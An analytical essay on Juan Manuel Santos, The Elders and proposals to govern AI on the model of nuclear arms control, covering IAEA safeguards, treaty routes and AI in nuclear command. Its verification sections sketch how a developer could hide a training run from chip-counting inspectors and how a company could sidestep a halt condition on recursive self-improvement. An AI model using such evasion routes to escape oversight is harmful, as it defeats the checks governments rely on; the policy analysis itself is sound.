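# Juan Manuel Santos's case for international AI governance modelled on nuclear arms control

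## Santos, The Elders and how nuclear arms control works

Juan Manuel Santos was president of Colombia from 2010 to 2018 and received the Nobel Peace Prize in 2016 for his efforts to end the country's civil war, which had lasted more than fifty years. Before his presidency he worked as a journalist and a diplomat, and ran the ministries of trade, finance and defence. As defence minister from 2006 to 2009 he directed the war on the FARC guerrillas, with whom he later made peace. In January 2019 he joined The Elders, an independent group of former heads of state and other public figures that Nelson Mandela founded in 2007. On 31 October 2024 The Elders (2024) announced him as their new chair, succeeding Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland.

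Santos and The Elders want governments to control artificial intelligence by international agreement, with nuclear arms control as a precedent. In 2023 The Elders, with Santos among the signatories, asked for a treaty and an international safety agency for AI, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. How well this precedent supports their case depends on what nuclear arms control consists of. It is less unified than the name suggests, and some parts have worked much better than others.

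### A group without formal power

The Elders' *Annual Review 2025* (2026) lists eleven members. Seven have led a country: Santos, Robinson, Gro Harlem Brundtland of Norway, Helen Clark of New Zealand, Ellen Johnson Sirleaf of Liberia, Ernesto Zedillo of Mexico and Elbegdorj Tsakhia of Mongolia. The others are Graça Machel, the deputy chair, who was Mozambique's education minister; Zeid Ra'ad Al Hussein, a former UN human rights chief; Hina Jilani, a Pakistani human rights activist; and Denis Mukwege, a Congolese doctor who campaigns against sexual violence in war. Five more people, including former UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon, have emeritus status. Only Jilani comes from a state with nuclear weapons, and none of the eleven comes from the United States or China, the two countries that lead in AI. That helps the group's claim to independence, but it also means that no current member has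 held office in either government whose consent an AI treaty would need most.

The idea for The Elders came from the businessman Richard Branson and the musician Peter Gabriel, who took it to Mandela in 2001. Mandela was guarded at first, partly because the UN might disapprove of a self-appointed body working in its field (Brown, 2025, *I was given a masterclass by the world's most secretive peacemakers*). Existing members still choose new ones, and the choice must be unanimous.

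Donors fund The Elders through a charity that had an income of £3.6 million in 2025 and employed 21 people on average. Members draw no salary, though the charity spent about £621,000 on their travel that year. Donors get seats on an Advisory Council, which includes Branson, Gabriel and people from the Skoll Foundation and the Dutch Postcode Lottery. The lottery gave about £500,000 in 2025. The Charity Commission's *Financial history THE ELDERS FOUNDATION* shows no income from government grants or contracts between 2020 and 2024. The group therefore doesn't rely on government money, but it could lose its funding if a fairly small number of philanthropists withdrew.

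Santos told Brown that the Elders have "no armies, no budgets" and work with their experience and "the little moral authority that we have". The Elders' *How we work* lists their methods as private talks with leaders, public advocacy, and partnerships with other organisations. It is hard to establish whether these methods change what governments do. The members keep their private diplomacy confidential because they think they would lose their access if they boasted, so most of the evidence consists of cases the group itself has chosen.

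People around The Elders most readily cite Kenya in 2008, where Kofi Annan, Desmond Tutu and Machel intervened after a disputed election had led to ethnic killing, and the rival leaders agreed to share power. Annan and Machel were also acting for an African Union panel, so the credit is not the group's alone. More recently, The Elders supported private retreats for negotiators of the Pandemic Agreement, which member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted in May 2025. The WHO's director-general sent a letter of thanks. But the United States stayed out, and at the end of 2025 governments had still not settled the annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits from them.

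Russia shows the limits more plainly. Six Elders met Vladimir Putin in Moscow in 2015, but he has refused to see them since they called for a tribunal on Russia's aggression against Ukraine. Santos described this to Brown as a "permanent dilemma" between stating principles in public and keeping the access that private diplomacy needs. The group's chief executive, Alistair Fernie, wrote in the annual review that people often told him in 2025 that moral authority does not work on leaders who don't respect it, and that he thought there was truth in that.

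The Elders issue statements as a group, but members also write and speak for themselves and sometimes sign appeals with outsiders. In 2025, for example, Santos and other Nobel laureates published an article urging the United States to reduce nuclear risks. The Elders do not automatically share the positions Santos takes in such appeals, and he does not automatically share theirs.

The Elders worked on nuclear weapons before they worked on AI. Their strategy for 2023 to 2027 began with programmes on the climate crisis, pandemics, nuclear weapons and conflict. In 2025 they spent £859,000 on the nuclear programme and held a board meeting in Hiroshima. In October of that year the board decided to add a programme on AI. A year later, The Elders' *We are recruiting* listed AI, climate, pandemics and nuclear weapons among the existential threats (dangers to humanity's survival or long-term future)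 that the group works on.

### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In December 1953 the US president, Dwight Eisenhower, proposed to the UN General Assembly that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and other fissionable material to an international agency, which would use it for medicine, farming and electricity. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb in 1949, and Britain in 1952. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957. Supplier states preferred to deal directly with their customers, so the agency never became the large store of nuclear fuel that Eisenhower had described, and its lasting job became inspection.

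The agency existed for more than a decade before most states had any general duty to admit its inspectors. That duty came with the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970, just over sixteen years after Eisenhower's speech. The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. Every other member joins as a non-nuclear state.

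Non-nuclear states promise never to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and to accept IAEA inspection of all their nuclear material. The five nuclear states promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help non-nuclear states make them. All members keep a right to peaceful nuclear technology and agree to share it. They also promise to pursue negotiations "in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament, an obligation that in practice falls on the five.

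The exchange is lopsided because the non-nuclear states' promise takes effect at once and inspectors can check it, while the disarmament promise has no deadline, no numbers and no inspectorate. Non-nuclear states have complained about this ever since. Their complaint matters for any copy of the treaty in another field, because latecomers can expect a similar deal.

### What the inspectors count

Safeguards are the accounting, monitoring and inspections by which the IAEA checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. They work much like a financial audit. A non-nuclear state signs an agreement with the agency, then declares all its nuclear material and submits the design of each facility that handles any. After that, the state reports every receipt, shipment and loss.

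Inspectors then compare the books with the stock. They count fuel assemblies, weigh containers, measure radiation and send samples to laboratories. Between visits they rely on cameras, and on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. At intervals, usually about once a year, the operator of a plant takes a complete physical inventory, and the inspectors verify it and work out a figure called material unaccounted for:

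$$\text{MUF} = (\text{opening stock} + \text{additions} - \text{removals}) - \text{closing stock}$$

The gap between the amount of nuclear material on record and the amount found should be zero at a reactor whose fuel comes in whole, countable assemblies. At a plant that handles powders or liquids, the gap is almost never zero because every measurement carries some error, so inspectors have to judge whether it is larger than that error would explain.

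How large a gap matters depends on how much material makes a bomb. The IAEA's yardstick is the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which one cannot rule out that somebody could make a nuclear explosive, with an allowance for losses in manufacture. For plutonium it is 8 kilograms. For highly enriched uranium it is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. (Uranium counts as highly enriched when that isotope makes up at least a fifth of it.)

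These numbers determine how often inspectors check material as well as how precisely they must measure it. A state that already held separated plutonium might need only weeks to turn it into a weapon, so the agency aims to detect a diversion of such material within about a month. Precise accounting is harder at large plants. If a plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within one percent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors at such plants therefore rely heavily on cameras, seals and frequent checks instead of trusting the annual balance.

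Accounting also covers only what a state has declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq, an NPT member with a safeguards agreement, had been running a secret weapons programme. In 1997 the IAEA responded with an Additional Protocol that lets inspectors visit undeclared places and take environmental samples that reveal traces of enrichment or plutonium work. Accepting the protocol is voluntary, and most states have done so.

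If a discrepancy remains, the inspectors ask the state to explain it. If the explanation is inadequate, the agency's director general reports to its Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. The process is largely technical until it reaches the board, where it becomes political. The board can find the state in breach of its obligations and refer the case to the UN Security Council, which can demand compliance, impose sanctions, authorise force or do nothing. The council's five permanent members, each with a veto, are also the five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers.

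North Korea went through nearly the whole sequence. It joined the NPT in 1985 and admitted inspectors in 1992. Their samples indicated that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. The board referred the case to the Security Council in 1993, and the council asked North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions. A deal with the United States froze the plutonium programme for some years. When the deal collapsed, North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, which permits withdrawal at three months' notice. It tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors caught the discrepancy at the first opportunity, but the steps that were supposed to follow all failed.

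### Caps and bans

The NPT limits which countries may have nuclear weapons, but not how many the five permitted countries may have. Those limits have come from separate treaties between Washington and Moscow, beginning in 1972. The latest, New START, took effect in 2011 and held each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two governments verified compliance without the IAEA by exchanging data, notifying each other of movements, inspecting each other's bases and watching by satellite. They counted missiles, bombers and warheads, whereas the IAEA measures kilograms of nuclear material. Each side accepted inspection because it could inspect the other.

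The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons outright. It requires every member to give them up, including the states that held the largest stocks, and an agency in The Hague checks their destruction. The United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in 2023. The same rules apply to every member, which makes the convention easier to defend as fair, but not every member has complied. The agency's investigators found that Syria's air force used chemical weapons after Syria had joined. A comparable ban on nuclear weapons has been in force since 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has signed it.

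People who call for "nuclear-style" control of AI could therefore mean quite different things. Under a treaty like the NPT, the countries that already have the most dangerous systems would keep them and the rest would accept inspection. Under one like New START, the leading rivals would accept mutual limits. A ban would prohibit anyone from having such systems.

### The record

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that fifteen to twenty-five states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine do. South Africa built six bombs, then dismantled them and joined the NPT in 1991, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their soil. About 190 states belong to the treaty. The NPT is only part of the explanation. American security guarantees removed much of Japan's and West Germany's motive for building a bomb, American pressure stopped programmes in South Korea and Taiwan,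 and nuclear weapons are expensive. But the treaty let governments renounce them with some confidence that their neighbours were doing the same, and it is difficult to see what else would have done that.

Of the four nuclear-armed states outside the recognised five, North Korea left the NPT and India, Israel and Pakistan never joined it. The treaty has thus done least to restrain the states that most wanted the bomb. Iran is a member, but in June 2025 the IAEA's board found it in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined the attacks later that month. The Elders kept pressing privately for a nuclear agreement between Iran and the United States.

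The disarmament half of the bargain has fared worse. The world's stock of warheads fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, mostly through cuts by Washington and Moscow. But progress has been stalled for more than a decade, according to *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026), a speech by the head of the Arms Control Association, an American group that campaigns for disarmament. In 2026 the NPT's members ended their periodic review conference without an agreed outcome for the third time in a row. Kimball says the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states made sure the draft didn't commit them even to begin disarmament negotiations. The American delegation pointed to China's build-up and said it had offered talks among several powers, but Kimball considered the offer too vague to produce results.

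New START expired in February 2026, and no treaty now caps the two largest arsenals. Russia had already suspended its participation in 2023. In September, Kimball (2026) wrote in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the Trump administration had promised a new era of multilateral arms control but had since failed to engage constructively with either Russia or China. In the earlier speech, Kimball had proposed that the five recognised powers freeze their strategic launchers at present numbers: fewer than 800 each for the United States and Russia, an estimated 550 for China, including empty silos, and about 96 for France and Britain together. Satellites and other national intelligence could verify much of this, because silos, submarines and bombers are large and each side already knows roughly how many the others have.

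## 2023–2024: the proposal for an AI treaty and safety agency

The Elders began 2023 with a strategy that named three existential threats, none of them AI. Zedillo explained in *Reflections from the Elders' board meeting in Seoul* that they decided at that meeting in May that uncontrolled AI had become another. They ended the meeting with a public statement.

The statement almost certainly dates from 31 May 2023. In it, The Elders cite a warning about AI that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published on 30 May, and Robinson later referred to the statement as the group's "call from May 2023". *The Elders stress intergenerational collaboration in addressing global challenges* (Kwon, 2023) reports that the group also briefed the press in Seoul on a Wednesday, which was the 31st.

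The Elders argued that AI, without proper global regulation, "poses an existential threat to humanity". They warned that it could make an accidental nuclear launch or an engineered pandemic more likely, and that both terrorists and governments could misuse it. They argued that uncoordinated national rules would not be enough. They also opposed letting the industry regulate itself, as governments had largely done with the internet, because company heads were admitting that nobody fully understood what they were building. In their view, no existing agency had the mandate and expertise to keep AI safe, hold it to human rights law and share its benefits with poorer countries. The Elders therefore wanted a new international structure "drawing on the model of" the NPT and the IAEA.

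The claim of an existential threat was the most contested part. The Elders supported it mainly with the industry's own warnings, and McNamara noted in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (2024) that some experts saw little hard evidence for it. The claim about agencies is true if one body has to do everything on the list, but Nabil, in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, doubted that one body should. He wanted existing UN agencies to handle AI in their own fields, since autonomous weapons, facial recognition and economic development have little in common as policy problems.

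Even if all of this is right, it supports an international body with binding powers, but not yet a nuclear-style one. The case for a nuclear-style body also depends on AI resembling nuclear technology in the respects that made inspection work, and The Elders' statement contains no argument that it does. Robinson, then the chair, came closest to making one. In the statement she compared the moment to "the advent of the nuclear age in 1945", and she told Kwon's newspaper that the IAEA was "kind of a good model" because countries had forgone the bomb and received civil nuclear energy in return. She said that countries affected by AI but not building it should similarly get fairer digital access. Santos attended the briefing and signed the statement as one of eleven members.

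Nabil lists António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, among the supporters of a global AI agency, and Sam Altman of OpenAI among those who wanted something like the IAEA. Unlike most supporters of the idea, the Elders said how governments might create such an agency.

### The route through the International Law Commission

They encouraged "a country or group of countries" to ask, through the UN General Assembly, that the International Law Commission draft a treaty establishing an AI safety agency. The commission, a UN body of legal experts, drafts treaties but cannot make any state sign one. They did not name a country willing to make the request.

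The International Criminal Court was created this way, so its history gives a rough idea of the time needed. Trinidad and Tobago revived the proposal for a court in June 1989, according to the Coalition for the ICC's *ICC history*, and on 4 December the UN General Assembly referred the question to the commission without a vote. The table applies the court's pace to a hypothetical AI request in December 2023, during the first regular Assembly session after The Elders' statement.

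| Step | Criminal court | Time since request | AI agency at the same pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly refers the question | December 1989 | – | December 2023 |
| Commission adopts a draft | July 1994 | 4 years 7 months | July 2028 |
| Conference adopts the treaty | July 1998 | 8 years 7 months | July 2032 |
| Treaty enters into force | July 2002 | 12 years 7 months | July 2036 |

The UN General Assembly gave the commission a clear mandate to write a statute "as a matter of priority" only in November 1992, and the draft was ready within two years. The commission had an earlier text to build on, a court statute it wrote in the early 1950s that was shelved because of the Cold War. With a clear mandate from the first day, the AI timetable would shorten to about nine and a half years. Governments would spend most of that time negotiating and then ratifying the treaty, which no drafting body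 can speed up.

The IAEA took less than four years to set up after Eisenhower's speech, because a small group of interested governments worked out its statute among themselves. It is not obvious why The Elders preferred the commission. The commission gives small countries a say, which fits The Elders' insistence on including everyone, but it also allows a majority to adopt a text that the most important states reject. The Rome conference adopted the court's statute by 120 votes to 7, with 21 abstentions, and the United States and China voted against it. A criminal court can do useful work without those two countries, but an AI safety agency would have no access to most of the systems it was created for.

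The proposal made little progress. In May 2026, The Millennium Project (2026), a think tank on global futures, still listed a UN resolution to start a feasibility study for an AI agency as "for discussion".

### From an agency to a scientific panel

Santos's own words from this period are more cautious than the statement he had signed. In January 2024 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists kept its Doomsday Clock, a symbol of how close humanity is to destroying itself, at 90 seconds to midnight. Commenting in The Elders' *Collective resolve can steer humanity towards a better future*, Santos listed AI's "potential risks" with nuclear arms, pandemics and climate change as unprecedented dangers to human survival. His Spanish version omits the word "potential". He asked leaders to put aside their differences and look beyond the short term, but he didn't mention a treaty or an agency. That omission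 is weak evidence of his views, because the comment was only three paragraphs long and was about the clock.

The Elders (2024) published an open letter on 15 February with the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that had campaigned in 2023 for a pause in AI development. Santos signed it, as did the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and a former head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei. The signatories asked governments to relaunch nuclear arms control talks and conclude a pandemic treaty. On AI, they asked governments only to "start to build the global governance needed", and wrote that "we do not yet know how significant" its risks will be. Neither organiser opposed the nuclear model. The institute's *FLI on a Statement on AI Risk and Next Steps* had already recommended agreements like the NPT and organisations like the IAEA. The letter's text probably had to suit a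 very mixed list of people, including climate activists and musicians.

In a statement that The Elders published in the summer of 2024, Robinson deplored the "lack of progress", asked for binding global rules in place of voluntary promises, and reaffirmed the call for "an international AI safety body". She hoped for bold proposals from an advisory group that Guterres had set up. The group made seven recommendations in its final report that September, the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity*: a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, a standards exchange, a training network, a fund, a data framework, and an office in the UN secretariat. It did not recommend an agency, though the idea appears in the report under a heading with a question mark.

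On 21 October, ten days before announcing Santos as chair, The Elders (2024) welcomed the panel and the dialogue as "timely proposals" and urged governments to carry them out. They still described ungoverned AI as an existential threat and wanted "enforceable regulation", but they neither repeated nor withdrew their request for a treaty and an agency. Most likely, they were backing what governments were prepared to agree to.

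Governments agreed to modest measures. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) set up both bodies in August 2025, but neither can carry out inspections. The panel has 40 members, who write one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. The dialogue first met in Geneva in 2026. The July draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) also limited both bodies to non-military AI, which excludes accidental nuclear launch, one of The Elders' main concerns.

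### What inspectors could count

The case for fighting longer for the agency depends on whether inspectors could monitor AI roughly as they monitor uranium. Nabil thinks they could not, because nuclear energy needs reactors and fissile material, whereas the inputs that matter for AI, such as data, algorithms and trained models, are mostly digital and easier to get. McNamara replies that governments can track the computer chips used for training, much as they track weapons-grade material.

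An illustration gives the scale. The Elders name no threshold, so take a training run of $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk. The H100, an AI chip that Nvidia brought out in 2022, performs about $10^{15}$ operations a second at peak, and a large run might achieve 40 percent of that. With 10,000 chips the run takes

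$$\frac{10^{25}}{10{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4} = 2.5 \times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 29\ \text{days}.$$

Ten thousand of these chips need a large building and more than ten megawatts of power, so inspectors could look for them. Inspectors could also start where the chips are made, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips.

Inspectors would face difficulties similar to those of the IAEA. To avoid detection, a developer could spread the run over about 290 days on 1,000 chips. At a very large site, the accounting error is enough to hide a run, just as it can hide plutonium at a large reprocessing plant. If a site has a million such chips and inspectors can account for their use to within one percent, 10,000 chips could remain unaccounted for, enough for one run of this size every month.

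One difference from plutonium seems more serious to me than either of these problems, though it gets less attention.

The computing needed for a given AI ability falls as developers find better methods, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb is fixed by physics. An agency would therefore have to keep lowering its computing threshold, bringing more companies and universities under inspection each time.

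Counting chips also doesn't show what they were used for. In one method researchers have proposed, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training. Inspectors then pick a stretch of the training at random, rerun it on chips they trust, and check that the declared data and code lead from one saved copy to the next. Rival governments have not yet used this method with each other. MacCarthy points out in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* that Washington and Moscow worked together during the Cold War on satellite monitoring, on-site inspection and data exchange for missiles. If that is a guide, rivals can develop verification methods together before they trust each other.

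### Owners and copies

Governments own and guard nuclear weapons, while private companies build most advanced AI. Nabil therefore considers an agency designed to monitor governments and nuclear plants a poor fit for AI. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the IAEA inspects many reactors run by private utilities, and the state is accountable to the agency for their nuclear material, whoever owns it. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention also visit commercial chemical plants. Private ownership does change domestic politics, however. McNamara observes that strict rules could reduce the United States' lead, and that AI experts are closer to commercial interests than the scientists in government nuclear programmes were.

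Copying is a much bigger problem, because AI models, unlike plutonium, can be copied. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, which an ordinary one-gigabit connection can move in about four and a half hours. Palacio wrote in *What AI Governance Demands* (2026) that proliferation is easy once software contains a capability. Often nobody needs to steal a model, because many developers publish theirs for anyone to download.

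Knowledge of how to build a nuclear bomb spread, as a copied AI model can, but the NPT survived because inspectors monitored the material instead of the knowledge. A copied model also needs chips to run. Holding the two-terabyte model in memory takes about 25 H100s, and running thousands of copies takes tens of thousands. Chip controls could therefore limit how widely a thief or a hostile state used a stolen model. They could not stop a small group from running one copy, which might be enough to help design a pathogen. An agency would have to act before developers release a model or lose control of it, so Palacio wants international rules for protecting model weights, the files that contain the parameters.

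### Peaceful uses and the two tiers

Robinson's bargain assumes that one can hand over the peaceful technology without the weapon. Uranium can be divided by enrichment level, since most power reactors run on fuel with three to five percent uranium-235 and weapons typically use around 90 percent. AI models have no such measurable line, and a model that helps a biologist design a vaccine may help someone else design a virus. However, developers can offer access over the internet while keeping the weights and refusing dangerous requests. A poorer country could then get many of the benefits without having the model itself, but it would depend on a foreign supplier who could cut it off.

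Governments do not agree on what the danger is, either. According to *AI’s greatest risk*, a commentary in the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, the United States emphasises existential risk, Europe emphasises ethics, and China emphasises safety as a "global public good". Nabil cites a warning from the narrower field of autonomous weapons. When the General Assembly voted on a non-binding resolution about them in 2023, India and Russia were among five states against, and China was among eight that abstained. Palacio proposes leaving low-risk tools mostly alone and reserving strict rules for models that could affect cybersecurity, biological design, military operations or critical systems. That seems right, because governments can agree to test for a dangerous ability without agreeing on a philosophy of AI risk.

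A copy of the NPT would also need a rule about who may keep the most dangerous systems, but the Elders proposed none. A cut-off date like the NPT's would favour the United States and China, and other countries would have good reason to distrust any promise made in return. The Elders know this well. Zedillo recommended the NPT as a model in the same newsletter in which he urged the nuclear powers to "live up at last" to their responsibilities under it. China would be one of the favoured countries, but it objects in principle to a few nations monopolising AI risk governance.

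The best reply is that an AI treaty could adopt the inspections used in nuclear arms control without giving some countries special rights. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the If Anyone Builds It campaign, would have governments prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans. Equal rules are easier to defend, but they would require the United States and China to give up the most. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, recalled how hard it was to agree even a joint statement with Beijing on human control of nuclear weapons. With the Chinese government, he wrote in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), there is "no such thing as low-hanging fruit".

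### Other models

Some lawyers would start with a less detailed treaty. Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, favour a framework convention, which sets broad aims first and leaves most of the detail to later protocols. Their version would also include specific obligations from the start wherever states already converge. This could produce a first agreement sooner, but governments might never negotiate the difficult protocols.

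Palacio, Spain's foreign minister from 2002 to 2004, bases her proposal on the 2015 Paris climate agreement, under which countries set their own targets, report on them and update them regularly. She would add shared definitions and thresholds, mandatory incident reporting, independent testing of dangerous models, and political bodies able to impose consequences. The Paris agreement's flexibility suits a technology that changes every few months. But the agreement lacks the measures she would add, and governments would resist them for the same reasons they would resist an inspectorate. The United States, the country that matters most, has also left the Paris agreement twice, so broad participation would not guarantee that it stayed in a similar agreement on AI.

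Disease surveillance departs further from the nuclear arms control model. Yang argued in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (2026) that nuclear arsenals belong to a handful of states and sit in known places, while most AI risk is not confined in this way. Chinese models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers reach many models, grew from a small minority in February 2026 to a majority in September. Yang therefore thinks a crisis hotline between two capitals covers only part of the problem, and wants an early-warning system.

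The existing system for disease rests on the International Health Regulations, which set out countries' rights and duties in health emergencies that could cross borders, as the WHO's *International health regulations* explains. A government that detects such an event must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing it. An AI version would be easier to agree on than inspections, since no one would have to open a data centre to foreigners, and it would suit incidents that start in one country and spread. But it would rely on governments to report their own bad news. In October 2026, the death of a Russian plague researcher tested the duty to notify the WHO, as Emanuel reported in *Global guidelines for sharing illness information date back to the 1850s* (2026). Notification also begins only after something has gone wrong, which is late for the kind of accident The Elders had in mind.

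## 2025–2026: the campaign under Santos's chairmanship

In their main AI documents of 2025 and 2026, Santos and The Elders did not repeat the 2023 request for a treaty and an agency. They still referred to nuclear weapons, but mostly to argue that AI makes nuclear war more likely and that governments have reached difficult agreements before.

### Warnings and a deadline

In January 2025 Santos helped unveil the Doomsday Clock in Washington, set at 89 seconds to midnight. AI was "racing ahead of our ability to govern it", he said in *Every second counts*, even though UN members had adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology, four months earlier. He singled out the danger of "automated warfare" between rival states that together hold more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. He urged governments to keep to the Paris climate goals and sign the treaty banning nuclear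 weapons, and he hoped President Trump would follow through on talks with Russia and China about reducing nuclear stockpiles. On AI, he made only a general appeal to leaders for good-faith dialogue.

Eight months later, Santos signed a much more specific proposal. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2025, warned of engineered pandemics, mass unemployment, large-scale manipulation and a loss of human control. It asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines", meaning bans on certain uses or behaviours of AI, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". Santos and Robinson signed as individuals, and The Elders are not among the organisations that joined. Other signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Anthropic's head of information security, a former director of the chemical weapons inspectorate, and several prominent Chinese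 academics.

The organisers left the choice of red lines to later talks between scientists and diplomats. Their first example was a ban on giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Leaving the list open made the appeal easier to sign, but it gave governments only fifteen months to agree on both the red lines and how to enforce them. *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI*, in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, predicted an "uphill battle". Within days Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to control AI centrally. By early December 2026 governments had not reached an agreement on red lines.

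The next appeal was broader and asked for less. On 27 March 2026, five Elders, including Santos, and eleven outside experts signed The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026). The experts included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. The signatories described harms already under way: armies putting commercial AI into weapons too early, mass surveillance and disinformation, and data centres draining power and water. They gave biological, chemical and nuclear risks one sentence. They asked governments worldwide to "manage" AI and wanted a more inclusive global dialogue with an essential role for the UN, but set no deadline and proposed no treaty.

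The text is probably vague because its signatories have different concerns. Bengio and Russell are best known for warning that people could lose control of AI, while Kate Crawford and Lucy Suchman have mostly studied the harm it does now. Both groups could accept this text, but the more dangers it covers, the less an agency like the IAEA would help, since inspectors who count chips can do nothing about discrimination or disinformation.

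### AI in nuclear command and control

Santos made a narrower and stronger argument in July 2026, at a conference of Nobel laureates on AI and nuclear war. The conference took place on the papal estate at Castel Gandolfo, two months after Pope Leo XIV published an encyclical on AI. More than 200 people attended, including nuclear specialists, religious leaders and AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Clarke, 2026, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*).

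Santos said in *AI must be developed and governed in the interests of humanity* that nuclear-armed states may accept in general terms that humans should control nuclear weapons. But he thought people understood too little about what happens as AI spreads through nuclear command and control, the people, procedures and systems that states use to monitor their nuclear weapons and to order and carry out launches. He argued that leaders are more likely to lose meaningful control as they rely more on AI for information, and that no existing nuclear agreement addresses this risk.

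This argument rests on how little time a nuclear decision allows, and doesn't require AI to resemble uranium. A missile fired from Russia reaches the United States in about half an hour, and one fired from a submarine near the coast may take less than half as long. In that time satellites and radars must detect the launch, officers must judge whether it is real, and a leader must decide whether to fire before the missiles land. AI could combine the sensor data, assess the threat or draft options for a response.

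Faster analysis could in principle give a leader more time. The gain disappears, however, if each side expects the other to decide faster and hurries to keep up. Extra minutes are also useful only to a leader who is prepared to doubt the machine, and a better machine makes doubt harder. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a real attack comes on one day in a million, that the warning system never misses one, and that it raises a false alarm on one day in a thousand. The chance that an alarm is real is then

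$$\frac{10^{-6}}{10^{-6} + 10^{-3}} \approx 0.1\%.$$

If AI cuts false alarms to one day in ten thousand, the chance that an alarm is real rises to about 1 percent. But officers would see a false alarm about every 27 years instead of every three, so hardly anyone on duty would ever have experienced one. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, dismissed a satellite warning of five American missiles, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more. The warning was false; sunlight on clouds had triggered it.

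Santos's claim about existing agreements is correct for treaties. Neither the NPT nor New START dealt with how a leader decides to use nuclear weapons. The closest precedent is a November 2024 statement by the American and Chinese presidents that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is a political promise that does not define human control or provide a way to check compliance.

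### The laureates' remedies

In his speech, Santos regretted that there was "no binding global governance mechanism for AI", but he didn't propose one. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), also known as the Rome Declaration, does propose remedies. Santos and Denis Mukwege signed it with the other participants.

The signatories wanted a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems, but they didn't define "reckless". They also insisted that an automated system should never make the final decision to launch. That rule is easier to agree on, because leaders have their own reasons for keeping that power. It would do little about the danger Santos described, because a president who has six minutes and approves whatever the system recommends has still made the final decision. Such a treaty would also be far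 harder to verify than New START. Satellite images show how many silos a country has but not what software runs in its bunkers, and no nuclear power is likely to let a rival study its command system.

They also asked nuclear states to conduct fail-safe reviews, in which each government checks its own forces for ways someone could use AI to seize or manipulate them. A government can do this without a treaty or admitting foreign inspectors, and it has good reason to be thorough because the weaknesses endanger it too. But a secret review does not reassure anyone else.

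The laureates also proposed that no organisation should start, and no government should permit, "fully-automated recursive self-improvement" without the means to monitor it and, if necessary, halt it. In that process, AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn, with no people involved. Two weeks later, as Clarke notes, more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders wrote in an appeal called "Pacing the Frontier" that they "could be close to automating AI research". That made the laureates' condition timely, but a company could evade it by having one engineer approve each step and saying that the process was not fully automated. The laureates also did not specify who would judge whether the means of halting it were good enough.

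The most detailed criticism came from *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) by Nikita Gryazin, a fellow at the European Leadership Network, a think tank that takes no positions of its own. Gryazin agreed that governments could not treat the AI and nuclear arms races separately, but argued that the two need different instruments. Governments can reduce and eventually eliminate stockpiles of warheads, but AI has no stockpile to destroy because it is a general-purpose technology that armed forces already use in intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations.

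Gryazin took the proposed treaty seriously but expected it to take time. Meanwhile, governments could exchange their principles for human control, give notice of exercises involving autonomous systems, and agree on how to contact each other about AI incidents. The model is the Vienna Document, under which European states, the United States and Canada tell each other about major military activities. Gryazin would judge such measures mainly by whether they give leaders more time, so also favoured tested hotlines and keeping fewer weapons ready for immediate launch. At a minimum, decision-makers should know when AI has produced an assessment, be able to question its assumptions, and have the time and authority to ignore it.

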